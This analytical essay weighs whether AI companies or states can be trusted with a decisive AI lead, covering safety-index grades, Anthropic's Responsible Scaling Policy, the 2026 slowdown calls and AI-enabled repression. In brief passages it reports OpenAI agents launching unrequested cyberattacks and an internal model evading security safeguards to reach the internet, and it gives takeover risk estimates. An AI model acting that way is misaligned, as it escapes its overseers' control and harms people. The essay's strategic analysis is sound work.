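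A limit on a leader is mainly evidence about what the leader can do. It becomes evidence about character if the leader asked for it, obeyed it even when that harmed the leader's interests, or tried to remove it. For example, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, a California AI safety law, and changed its position on legislation in Illinois within a month.

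These limits apply to companies, and several give the government more power. Someone judging the US or Chinese government as a possible leader therefore has to ask separately what restrains that government. Useful evidence includes whether courts have ruled against it on something it cared about, whether it complied, and whether its officials can refuse an unlawful order and keep their jobs. A constitution that promises these things is no stronger evidence than a company's published policy.

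### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index is the best-known attempt to grade AI companies on evidence like this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, published the Summer 2026 edition in July. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence available by June 3.

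| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
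| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The scores follow the American system, in which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The companies that failed overall are American (xAI), Chinese (DeepSeek) and French (Mistral).

Existential safety was the weakest domain. It covers whether a company has a credible strategy for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, how it monitors its AI systems internally, and whether it does or supports relevant research. Six of the nine companies failed. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three, which got better grades mainly for their research and support for outside researchers. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself, at the risk of irreversibly losing control. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

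Some reviewers doubted the main technical methods. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might reveal that a system is dangerous without providing a way to stop it. One reviewer also objected that this approach ignores the setting in which people use the model.

The Index has important limits as evidence of character. It relies mostly on public information, so it often can't show whether a company does little or just doesn't disclose what it does. The institute can't verify companies' claims and assumes that official reports are true. The institute also acknowledges that the Index's focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, which is harder to measure.

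Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the institute's survey. The four companies that didn't answer have the four lowest scores. This is probably partly because careless companies are less willing to answer questions, and partly because not answering lowered their grades.

The grades also depend on who gives them. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the averages. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A reader who opposes such a prohibition would not fault a company for refusing.

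Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It sees open models as a check on a handful of companies that would otherwise decide in private what is safe for everyone. The disagreement is partly about whether misuse or concentrated power is the greater danger, since releasing a powerful model openly may make misuse more likely while spreading power more widely.

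Companies can also learn to do well on the test. The Future of Life Institute advises each company on how to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". This is a sensible way to encourage improvement, but once every company publishes a whistleblowing policy because graders look for one, having a policy will no longer separate good companies from bad ones. Reviewers have already found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies.

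### What the Index measures

The Index mostly measures caution. Its domains on risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety cover how a company identifies and handles danger, and its current-harms domain mostly covers how safe the company's products already are.

It partly measures **accountability**. Ten indicators cover what a company tells outsiders, and three more cover whether employees can report problems safely. These help others see what a leader is doing. It has less on whether anyone can correct or remove the leader, but the reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

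The Index covers very little about a company's aims. One indicator covers military use of AI, and another covers whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. None covers what the company would do with a decisive strategic advantage, or who would then be giving orders to its AI. A power-seeking company could get excellent grades if it tested its models thoroughly, published the results and treated whistleblowers well. The Index also doesn't grade governments, so it can't show whether a US or Chinese national project would be better than a private one.

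A strategist can use the Index to compare how carefully companies behave now, but judging a leader's aims takes other evidence, such as the kinds of power the leader has turned down. Money, political influence and unrestricted access to the best AI are useful for almost any goal, while control over one specific thing, like a missile warning system, is useful mainly to someone who cares about that thing. A power-seeker would find it difficult to imitate for long a leader who repeatedly accepts narrow responsibilities and gives up broad power when it conflicts with the stated mission.

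### Does conduct today predict conduct with decisive power?

A leader may behave well today partly because of constraints that decisive power would weaken. Yoder argues that this is a general problem with rising powers. A state that expects to become stronger has a reason to cooperate while others can still oppose it, so its cooperation reveals little about what it will do once they can't.

The earlier example shows how much constraints weaken the evidence from a leader's behavior. Suppose 90% of benign leaders keep a certain promise, and 80% of malign leaders keep it too because they would be punished for breaking it. Seeing a leader keep the promise raises the probability that it is benign from 70% to only 72%. If malign leaders had nothing to fear, perhaps only 10% would keep the promise, and seeing a leader keep it would raise the probability to 95%. But outsiders can't observe how a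 leader behaves without fear of punishment until it no longer has anything to fear from them.

Bad behaviour under constraint is more informative than good behaviour. A consistent finding from models of reassurance, Yoder reports, is that the greediest states often pursue their aims straight away without bothering to seem friendly. A leader that abuses its power while others can still punish it is unlikely to improve when they can't, unless the punishment provoked the abuse.

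Outsiders can also look at how a leader behaves where it already faces few constraints. For a company, this includes its internal operations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its systems "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Meta has enforced an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising it. For a government, the equivalent might be how it treats prisoners, foreigners or people in territories it occupies. None of these situations amounts to decisive power, but they are closer to it than public statements are.

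### Does power corrupt rulers or improve them?

Even perfect knowledge of a leader's present character would not be enough to predict their future character, because power could change it. The usual view is that power corrupts. In 2026, some writers on AI safety debated the opposite view, that truly secure power would make most rulers better.

The optimistic argument starts from the claim that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others. How they behave depends heavily on their circumstances. Fear and competition make people behave worse, and past rulers faced plenty of both. Nobody in history has held power that was both absolute and secure, and a king who lost the throne might be tortured to death along with his family.

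A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rival to fear. Generosity would cost the ruler almost nothing, because AI could make everyone rich and still leave the ruler an enormous fortune. The optimists attribute much of the suffering under past rulers to greed or ignorance, both of which superintelligence would make unnecessary. They cite the party chief of Ryazan, a region of the Soviet Union, who promised to triple meat production and had so many animals slaughtered that output collapsed in later years. An honest superintelligent adviser would have warned against the plan.

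The last step in the argument is that the ruler would have decades or centuries to reflect, hear criticism and ask the AI whether the critics were right. On this view, people rarely choose to lock themselves into their current opinions, because that means giving up some of their own freedom, so a moderately decent ruler would tend to become a better one.

Even this optimistic case includes a 1–10% risk of a very bad outcome, mainly because a sadist or someone without empathy might gain control. The transition could also be rough. The conclusion is only that concentrated power may be safer than giving many people AI that can invent new weapons and improve itself, not that it is safe. The preferred option is still to wait until there is a better plan.

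The 1–10% figure is an informal guess. Greenblatt's first estimate of the risk of AI takeover under the most cooperative plan was 7%, so even if the optimists are right, the ruler could pose as much danger as the AI.

Critics reply with the case of Leopold II, who was king of the Belgians and personally ruled the Congo at the same time. He treated his Belgian subjects fairly well and the Congolese horribly. His character can't explain the difference, since he was the same man in both places. He shared power with a parliament in Belgium, while in the Congo he answered to almost nobody.

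The optimists answer that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with superintelligence could get without forced labour. But people can also suffer under a ruler who does not need their labour. The early United States mostly did not need Native Americans to work for it, but it wanted their land and drove them off it. A ruler with AI might be rich enough to leave everyone alone, but people would still have to hope that the ruler wanted nothing they had.

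Good intentions may not help if the ruler has a strong ideology or religion. Such a ruler could sincerely try to improve people by "curing" them of being gay, or by raising children to fit a political ideal, and nobody could refuse. The ruler might also ignore an honest AI adviser. Rulers have often preferred people who agree with them, and the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Anthropic's model suggests that governments also dislike AI that can refuse. An adviser that always agrees would let the ruler's beliefs become even less accurate.

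There is also historical evidence that ordinary people do better when they have some power over their rulers. India had repeated famines under British rule, including one in Bengal in 1943 that killed around three million people. It has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947. Many other things changed too, but a government that needs votes has a stronger reason to prevent mass starvation.

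The psychological evidence is much less direct. Experiments on power typically give volunteers control over other people's pay or tasks for a short time, which is very different from ruling the world. Everyday experience doesn't clearly favour the optimists either. Many people in rich countries are physically safe and comfortable, yet they still worry about status and what others think of them. Comfort can also make people complacent. A three-year-old who got everything it asked for and faced only the difficulties it chose would probably not grow into an especially wise adult.

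Even if most people would rule well, rulers are not chosen at random. Suppose 1 person in 100 is cruel enough to produce a terrible outcome, and such people are ten times as likely as others to reach the top. Then about 9% of those at the top would be that cruel. The optimists accept that malevolent people are overrepresented among the powerful, but point out that people also gain power by being trustworthy and cooperative.

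The historical record is about insecure rulers, as the optimists say, so neither side has observed how a secure one behaves, and no example supports the optimists' prediction. Leopold's case makes it hard to believe that decency will survive without accountability. The optimists' argument is also mostly about what happens after many years of reflection, and people living through the first decade could suffer badly even if the ruler eventually improved.

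Both sides also think that fighting for power makes people worse, and this matters more in the near term. A company or country with a lead of a few months is still in that fight and knows it could lose. So even someone who accepts the optimistic theory should expect a leader's character to get worse while it is gaining decisive power, when it would make its most important decisions.

### Common errors

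People often judge the chief executive instead of the institution. The Index's reviewers found a gap between the public statements of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and the political conduct of Google, which they considered largely uncooperative on policy. Elon Musk personally supported SB 1047, a proposed California AI safety law, while his company xAI stayed silent on most policy questions. A sincere chief executive who decided the company was dangerous might be unable to shut it down, because investors and directors could appoint someone else.

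A good institution may not always be able to restrain its leader. Today a chief executive who wants to hide something in a new model needs help from many engineers, any of whom could object or tell a journalist. If AI takes over their work, far fewer people will be able to do so. The chief executive's character will then matter more, and a judgement based on the company's staff and culture may no longer apply.

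Another error is to favour one's own side. An American may see a US defence contract as patriotic and a Chinese one as sinister, and a Chinese observer may do the reverse. It helps to describe the behaviour without naming the actor and ask how often a malign leader would do the same. Two observers can reasonably start with different probabilities, but they should give a signal the same weight whichever government it comes from. If one thinks a government is 70% likely to be benign and the other thinks 30%, a signal that multiplies the odds by 10 should move them to about 96% and 81%.

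Comparable behaviour can also look different in different countries. American companies publish many voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies are bound by rules that can bring fines of up to 5% of turnover or the loss of a licence. The Future of Life Institute warns that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because of this system. That doesn't excuse every gap, since China has no binding national rules that explicitly address risks from the most advanced AI. But a comparison would favour American companies if it counted published promises and Chinese ones if it counted legal penalties.

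Finally, treating character as fixed is a mistake, because a leader's intentions can shift even if they were sincere at the start. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use of their AI, and all four weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their systems became too dangerous. Change can also go the other way. Between the Index's December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A five-year strategy based on either company's reputation would have needed revising within eight months.

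## What a reckless company would do with a lead

A lead lowers the risk from AI only if the leader uses some of it for safety work. If a company has a six-month lead, using 10% of it for safety gives about 18 days for that work, while using 70% gives 4.2 months.

If both leads double from six months to a year, the reckless company gains another 0.6 months of safety time and the careful one another 4.2. The reckless company would need a lead of three and a half years to get as much safety time as the careful one gets from six months. Getting it to spend 70% of its existing lead on safety would produce the same amount.

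The reckless company also has 5.4 months left to build stronger systems, which usually need more safety work. If AI has doubled the pace of research, those months bring as much progress as 10.8 months did before. The company could therefore have more time for safety work than a developer with no lead and still be in more danger.

A company that waits for a month uses up a month of its lead, unless its rivals wait too. Moving staff from development to safety also shrinks the lead, because development slows down.

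### Why a company may not spend its lead

The simplest reason to release a finished model is money, because a company that holds it back can't sell it but still has to pay for chips and staff. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had just made a profit two quarters in a row and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

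However, investors don't always punish a delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on November 30 on news that it was holding back its next model. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought the delay was too short to matter. If investors do reward caution, companies will probably be more cautious, but a delay will then reveal less about a company's character.

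Uncertainty about rivals makes a lead feel shorter than it is. Suppose a company thinks it is six months ahead, but its lead is equally likely to be two months or ten. If it spends 4.2 months on safety, it has a 50% chance of falling behind. To be sure of staying ahead, it has to assume the lead is two months and spend less than that on safety.

Secrecy adds to this problem. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, explaining that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason for secrecy, but if every company does the same, none of them can tell how much time it has to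 spare.

Finally, a company may believe that a worse actor would take over if it slowed down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, gives the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first as one reason why stopping or pausing development would be undesirable. This is a serious argument against a delay longer than the company's lead. It is much weaker against a shorter delay, because a company that is six months ahead and waits four months is still ahead. To reject the shorter delay, the company has to argue that its lead is smaller than it looks or that it needs to stay far ahead of its rivals.

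Amodei also admits a tension in Anthropic's strategy. A leading company has more influence over how carefully others work, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. A careful company that races for a lead may therefore use up some of the time it hoped to gain.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest record of how a company's promises can change under competition. Anthropic published this voluntary framework for catastrophic risks in September 2023. It was the first of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

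The original policy specified the safeguards each level of AI capability would need. If Anthropic reached a level before its safeguards were ready, it would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company could keep the risks acceptable.

The early versions also had an exception for reckless rivals, which Williams and Freund trace in a footnote. Version 1 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when Anthropic's AI could help to stop it.

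Version 2, from October 2024, extended the exception from emergencies to ordinary competition with a less careful company. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, even if there was no bad actor or imminent catastrophe. In return, Anthropic would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

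Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026 and removed the pause commitment.

| Version | Main promise | If a rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause if safeguards are not ready | May loosen restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Pause if safeguards are not ready | May lower safeguards if the rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones |
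| 3.0 to 3.4 (since February 2026) | Keep existing protections and report on risk | May go ahead, but has to explain why |

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic reasons that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

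Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from being honest about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic did add some constraints. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' AI would be dangerous anyway, it must use the report to compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The report needs approval from the company's board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors.

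Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use its exception, or drop the promise openly. They prefer the last, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They also value the Risk Reports and note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

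They still have substantial concerns. They expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then justifies deployment will get much less attention. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to lower their own standards. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

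The change also reversed the default when evidence is missing. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them. It now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Companies rarely know enough about each other to be sure of either, so the new policy usually favours going ahead when there is doubt.

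Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the original promise was more binding than it was. Karpf objects more broadly that the industry should not police itself at all. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, he offered to help set the pace of the AI race while his company was winning it.

Falling behind a reckless rival might make things worse, as Anthropic argues, but this objection is still persuasive because Anthropic can change its promises when they become hard to keep. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Trust.

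### What Anthropic promises to do if it leads

An appendix to the policy, Appendix A, sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
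- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

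The appendix contains no promise to delay if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when a company is under the most pressure to rush.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads also has a time limit. It applies "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and regards anything above two months as significant. It would delay for up to four months, or two-thirds of its lead, which is close to what the careful company in the opening example uses. After that, the promise would no longer require it to wait, even if it still could not show that the model was safe. With a three-month lead, it would delay for a month at most, and probably not at all, because a competitor that close might soon have a similar model.

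Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, but the three promises have the same wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and was still listed as current on December 2. Version 3.1 clarified that the company might pause in other situations too, and the appendix now adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so, but neither change requires it to.

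The definition of a highly capable model has changed more. Version 3.0 defined it as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and this doubling looks likely to lead to even faster progress.

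On November 10, Anthropic told US regulators that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

This could satisfy the first half of the condition if Anthropic led, since the company expects models at this level. The second half is much harder to satisfy. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei thinks the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that Google DeepMind has credited self-improving AI for its latest gains. Clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach the same level would be hard to find, so the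 promise probably does not apply.

Even a company that wants to keep such a promise may be late to notice that it applies. If it has a six-month lead and notices two months late, it has only four months left to use. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the company's private figures, against a threshold of 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then. Anthropic has also told investors that it noticed a past acceleration only after it had happened.

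### Promises at other companies

OpenAI made a more generous promise in its 2018 Charter, which set out its principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

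Suppose one company is two months ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI stops competing, the company's lead grows from two months to eight without the company speeding up. A leader that uses 70% of its lead for safety work would then have 5.6 months for it instead of 1.4, while one that uses 10% would have 0.8 months instead of 0.2.

Unlike Anthropic's promises about its own conduct, OpenAI's Charter promise depends on the leader being careful. But OpenAI decides whether a rival counts as value-aligned and safety-conscious, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that none does. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic in late 2026, when Anthropic's models led a major index.

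Other safety frameworks allow a company to do less if its rivals do less:

- **OpenAI**, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.
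- **Google DeepMind**, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.
- **Meta**, in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, set its risk thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A model that adds little to what people can already do with other tools could fall below them, so a rival's release can affect the result.

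OpenAI's version is the most demanding, because the company has to admit publicly what it is doing and keep its standard above its rival's. But a careless developer can still lead a more careful one to lower its standard, and if several companies have rules like this, the least careful can affect all of them.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On September 12, Amodei called for the industry to improve AI more slowly. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that this had changed, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

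Amodei gave two reasons for the urgency. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

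Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described growing support among the heads of the largest AI companies.

Amodei had warned that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, and had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the subscribers consider the company leaders' public support for slowing down an unlawful agreement among competitors.

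A lawsuit gives companies a reason, or an excuse, to avoid discussing a joint slowdown, even though it does not establish that anyone broke the law. That leaves them with promises each can make alone, such as those in Anthropic's appendix, where a company responds to what its rivals have demonstrably done. A law that applied to every company would avoid this problem because the companies would not need to agree with each other.

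Meanwhile, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was collecting its evidence when Amodei published his essay. His call for a slowdown had therefore not yet produced much safety time. It could still have been sincere, since a company can want a slowdown that it is unwilling to begin alone.

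The first substantial delays were unilateral. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic had no incident that forced it to delay, but it announced on November 30 that it had put off the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January.

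Constantin writes that Anthropic planned to use the time to improve the models' alignment and protect their weights better, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of the most senior people working on capabilities. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

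Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. How substantial depends on Anthropic's true lead, since six weeks is about 23% of a six-month lead but nearly 70% of a two-month one. It is little more than a tenth of the extra year that Amodei hoped for in September. Some of the work serves the company as well as the public, since protecting a model's weights stops competitors from stealing them.

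Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Amodei has proposed a longer, legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to the Russian business outlet РБК's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026).

A careful company under pressure might ask for such a rule, but so might a less scrupulous one that wants to keep its lead. The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions, because it gave rivals time to catch up. Semafor reported earlier in the year that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, but Anthropic has since shown that a leading company can do so for at least six weeks.

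### Recklessness by temperament and under pressure

Two companies that neglect safety equally today can respond very differently to a longer lead. A company that is reckless by temperament, because it thinks the dangers are exaggerated or enjoys taking risks, spends about 10% of any lead on safety. A company that is reckless only under pressure wants to be careful but is afraid of losing, so it keeps a lead of perhaps four months over its nearest rival and spends any time beyond that on safety.

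| Lead | Reckless by temperament (10%) | Reckless under pressure (four-month cushion) | Careful (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3 months | 0 | 2.1 months |
| 6 months | 0.6 months | 2 months | 4.2 months |
| 12 months | 1.2 months | 8 months | 8.4 months |

With a three-month lead, the pressured company looks slightly worse than the one that is reckless by temperament, but with a year's lead it is almost as good as the careful company. Each month of lead beyond the cushion adds a full month of safety time.

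If the company that is reckless by temperament extends its lead from six months to twelve, it adds 0.6 months of safety time and 5.4 months of further development. Its rivals will be less able to respond if something goes wrong, so a wider lead probably makes such a company more dangerous. The wider lead would also give insiders who wanted to seize power more time to do so.

A legal requirement would do more good. A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would give the company two to three months for safety work, compared with the 0.6 months it would choose to spend from a six-month lead. If the same rule applied to its rivals, it would not have to give up any of its lead. The law would also need to require the safety work itself, since a company that doesn't believe in the dangers could let the time pass without doing any.

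A strategist can help the pressured company without making it more dominant. If the company has a six-month lead and keeps four months as a cushion, it has two months for safety work. Reducing the cushion to two months gives it four, as much as two extra months of lead would. Outside evaluators could show it how far behind its rivals are, and rules that bind everyone would make it less afraid of being overtaken while it waits.

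It is hard to tell whether a company is reckless by temperament or because of competition, since either kind can blame its rivals. Its behavior when the pressure falls is better evidence. If its lead grows from three months to nine and it still finds no time for safety, competition was probably not the main cause. The same is true if it always finds a new rival to fear, first another American company, then China, then some project that nobody has seen. The margin it wants to keep over rivals then grows as fast as its lead, so it never has time to spare for safety.

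Anthropic's delay suggests that pressure explains at least part of its behaviour, but six weeks is a small test. The highest grade in the AI Safety Index was only a C+, so a plan to widen a company's lead should not be based on the 70% in the opening example. The plan should specify how much of the extra time the company must spend on safety and who can check that it does.

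## What an authoritarian state would do with a lead

An authoritarian state with a lead in AI could do harm by losing control of its AI, as a reckless company might, or by keeping control and using the AI against people.

A regime that will do anything to stay in power has a strong reason not to build an AI that could overthrow it.

China is the main case, because no other authoritarian state is as close to the frontier.

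### How AI could make repression permanent

A regime that replaced its informers, soldiers and officials with AI would depend much less on people who might refuse orders. AI could also replace the workers whose goods and taxes support the regime.

A security service can collect far more messages, calls and camera footage than its staff could examine. AI could examine all of it and identify potential protest organisers before they have met each other. Drexel (2026) writes in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that Chinese companies are already experimenting with AI that predicts political dissent.

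Soldiers are a bigger weakness for a regime, because they may refuse to fire on a crowd. Suppose a crackdown depends on 100 commanders, each with a 2% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 87%, and one refusal can encourage more. If the crackdown depended instead on five people commanding armed drones, the chance would be about 10%.

Officials can leak a plan or quietly fail to carry it out, which an obedient AI system would not do. A government that got its income from automated factories would have less to fear from strikes and less reason to keep its people healthy and educated.

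All of this affects how long repression can last. A regime can become practically permanent without being invulnerable. As an invented example, a regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has an even chance of surviving for 34 years. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the regime would have an even chance of surviving for about 690 years.

Even a ruler protected by AI would be vulnerable, because whoever operates the systems could turn them on the ruler. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies the Chinese elite, thinks the Chinese leadership fears that someone inside the Communist Party could use AI to usurp the party's power (*Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel). Such a coup might replace the ruler without making anyone else freer.

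A regime doesn't need an AI lead for most repression at home. A model a few months behind the best is probably good enough to read citizens' messages. An American lead therefore can't prevent lasting repression inside China, though it may affect how far that repression spreads. *2028*, an essay that describes two possible outcomes of the AI race, warns that if China overtakes the United States, the best models will "enable automated repression at scale". Drexel points out that Chinese "smart cities" with built-in surveillance are already spreading across poorer countries. Those countries' governments can buy these systems while China is still behind.

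### A future led by the Chinese Communist Party

Some AI safety writers who prefer an American lead concede that most people might live fairly well in a future led by the Chinese Communist Party. They reason mostly on utilitarian grounds, judging a future by how well people's lives go and giving no separate weight to democracy or human rights.

On this view, the party represses people because it is afraid of losing power. If everyone knew that superintelligent AI had made a revolution impossible, the party could tolerate critical speech and even some protests. Drones could stop anyone who turned violent, so the police would have less reason to punish people for what they think. AI could also make central planning work much better, and would probably prevent disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation campaign that led to a huge famine.

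The argument has much more disturbing implications for minorities such as Tibetans and Uyghurs. The party might assimilate them by force or include few of them in the settlement of space, so almost everyone in the far future would belong to the majority. The persecution would then make little difference to average welfare across trillions of future lives. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the calculation, since a government would improve its score by eliminating the group it persecutes.

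Even proponents of this argument are unsure that the party would relax, because entrenched authoritarian regimes rarely have. Shih gives another reason for doubt, arguing that the party's leaders accept slower growth or worse public health to keep their power over banks or scientists, even when their political survival is not at stake. If so, greater security alone would not make them generous.

The same writers still prefer an American lead, mainly because they expect the party to slow moral progress. Over the past few centuries, people have come to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously. Much of this began in societies where people could argue for unpopular ideas. A party that decides which values are acceptable might never seriously ask, for example, whether some AI systems can suffer. These writers blame the political system more than Chinese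 culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is a liberal democracy.

They also mention charitable giving, which is 0.03% of GDP in China and 1.44% in the United States. This is weak evidence, because the two countries have very different economies and customs.

Whether moral progress outweighs everything else depends on how good the future could be. Suppose a fairly good future is worth 10 and an excellent one 1,000. If the party reliably produces the fairly good future, its expected value is 10. If an open society has a 5% chance of reaching the excellent future and otherwise reaches the fairly good one, its expected value is 59.5. With a 1% chance, the figure falls to 19.9.

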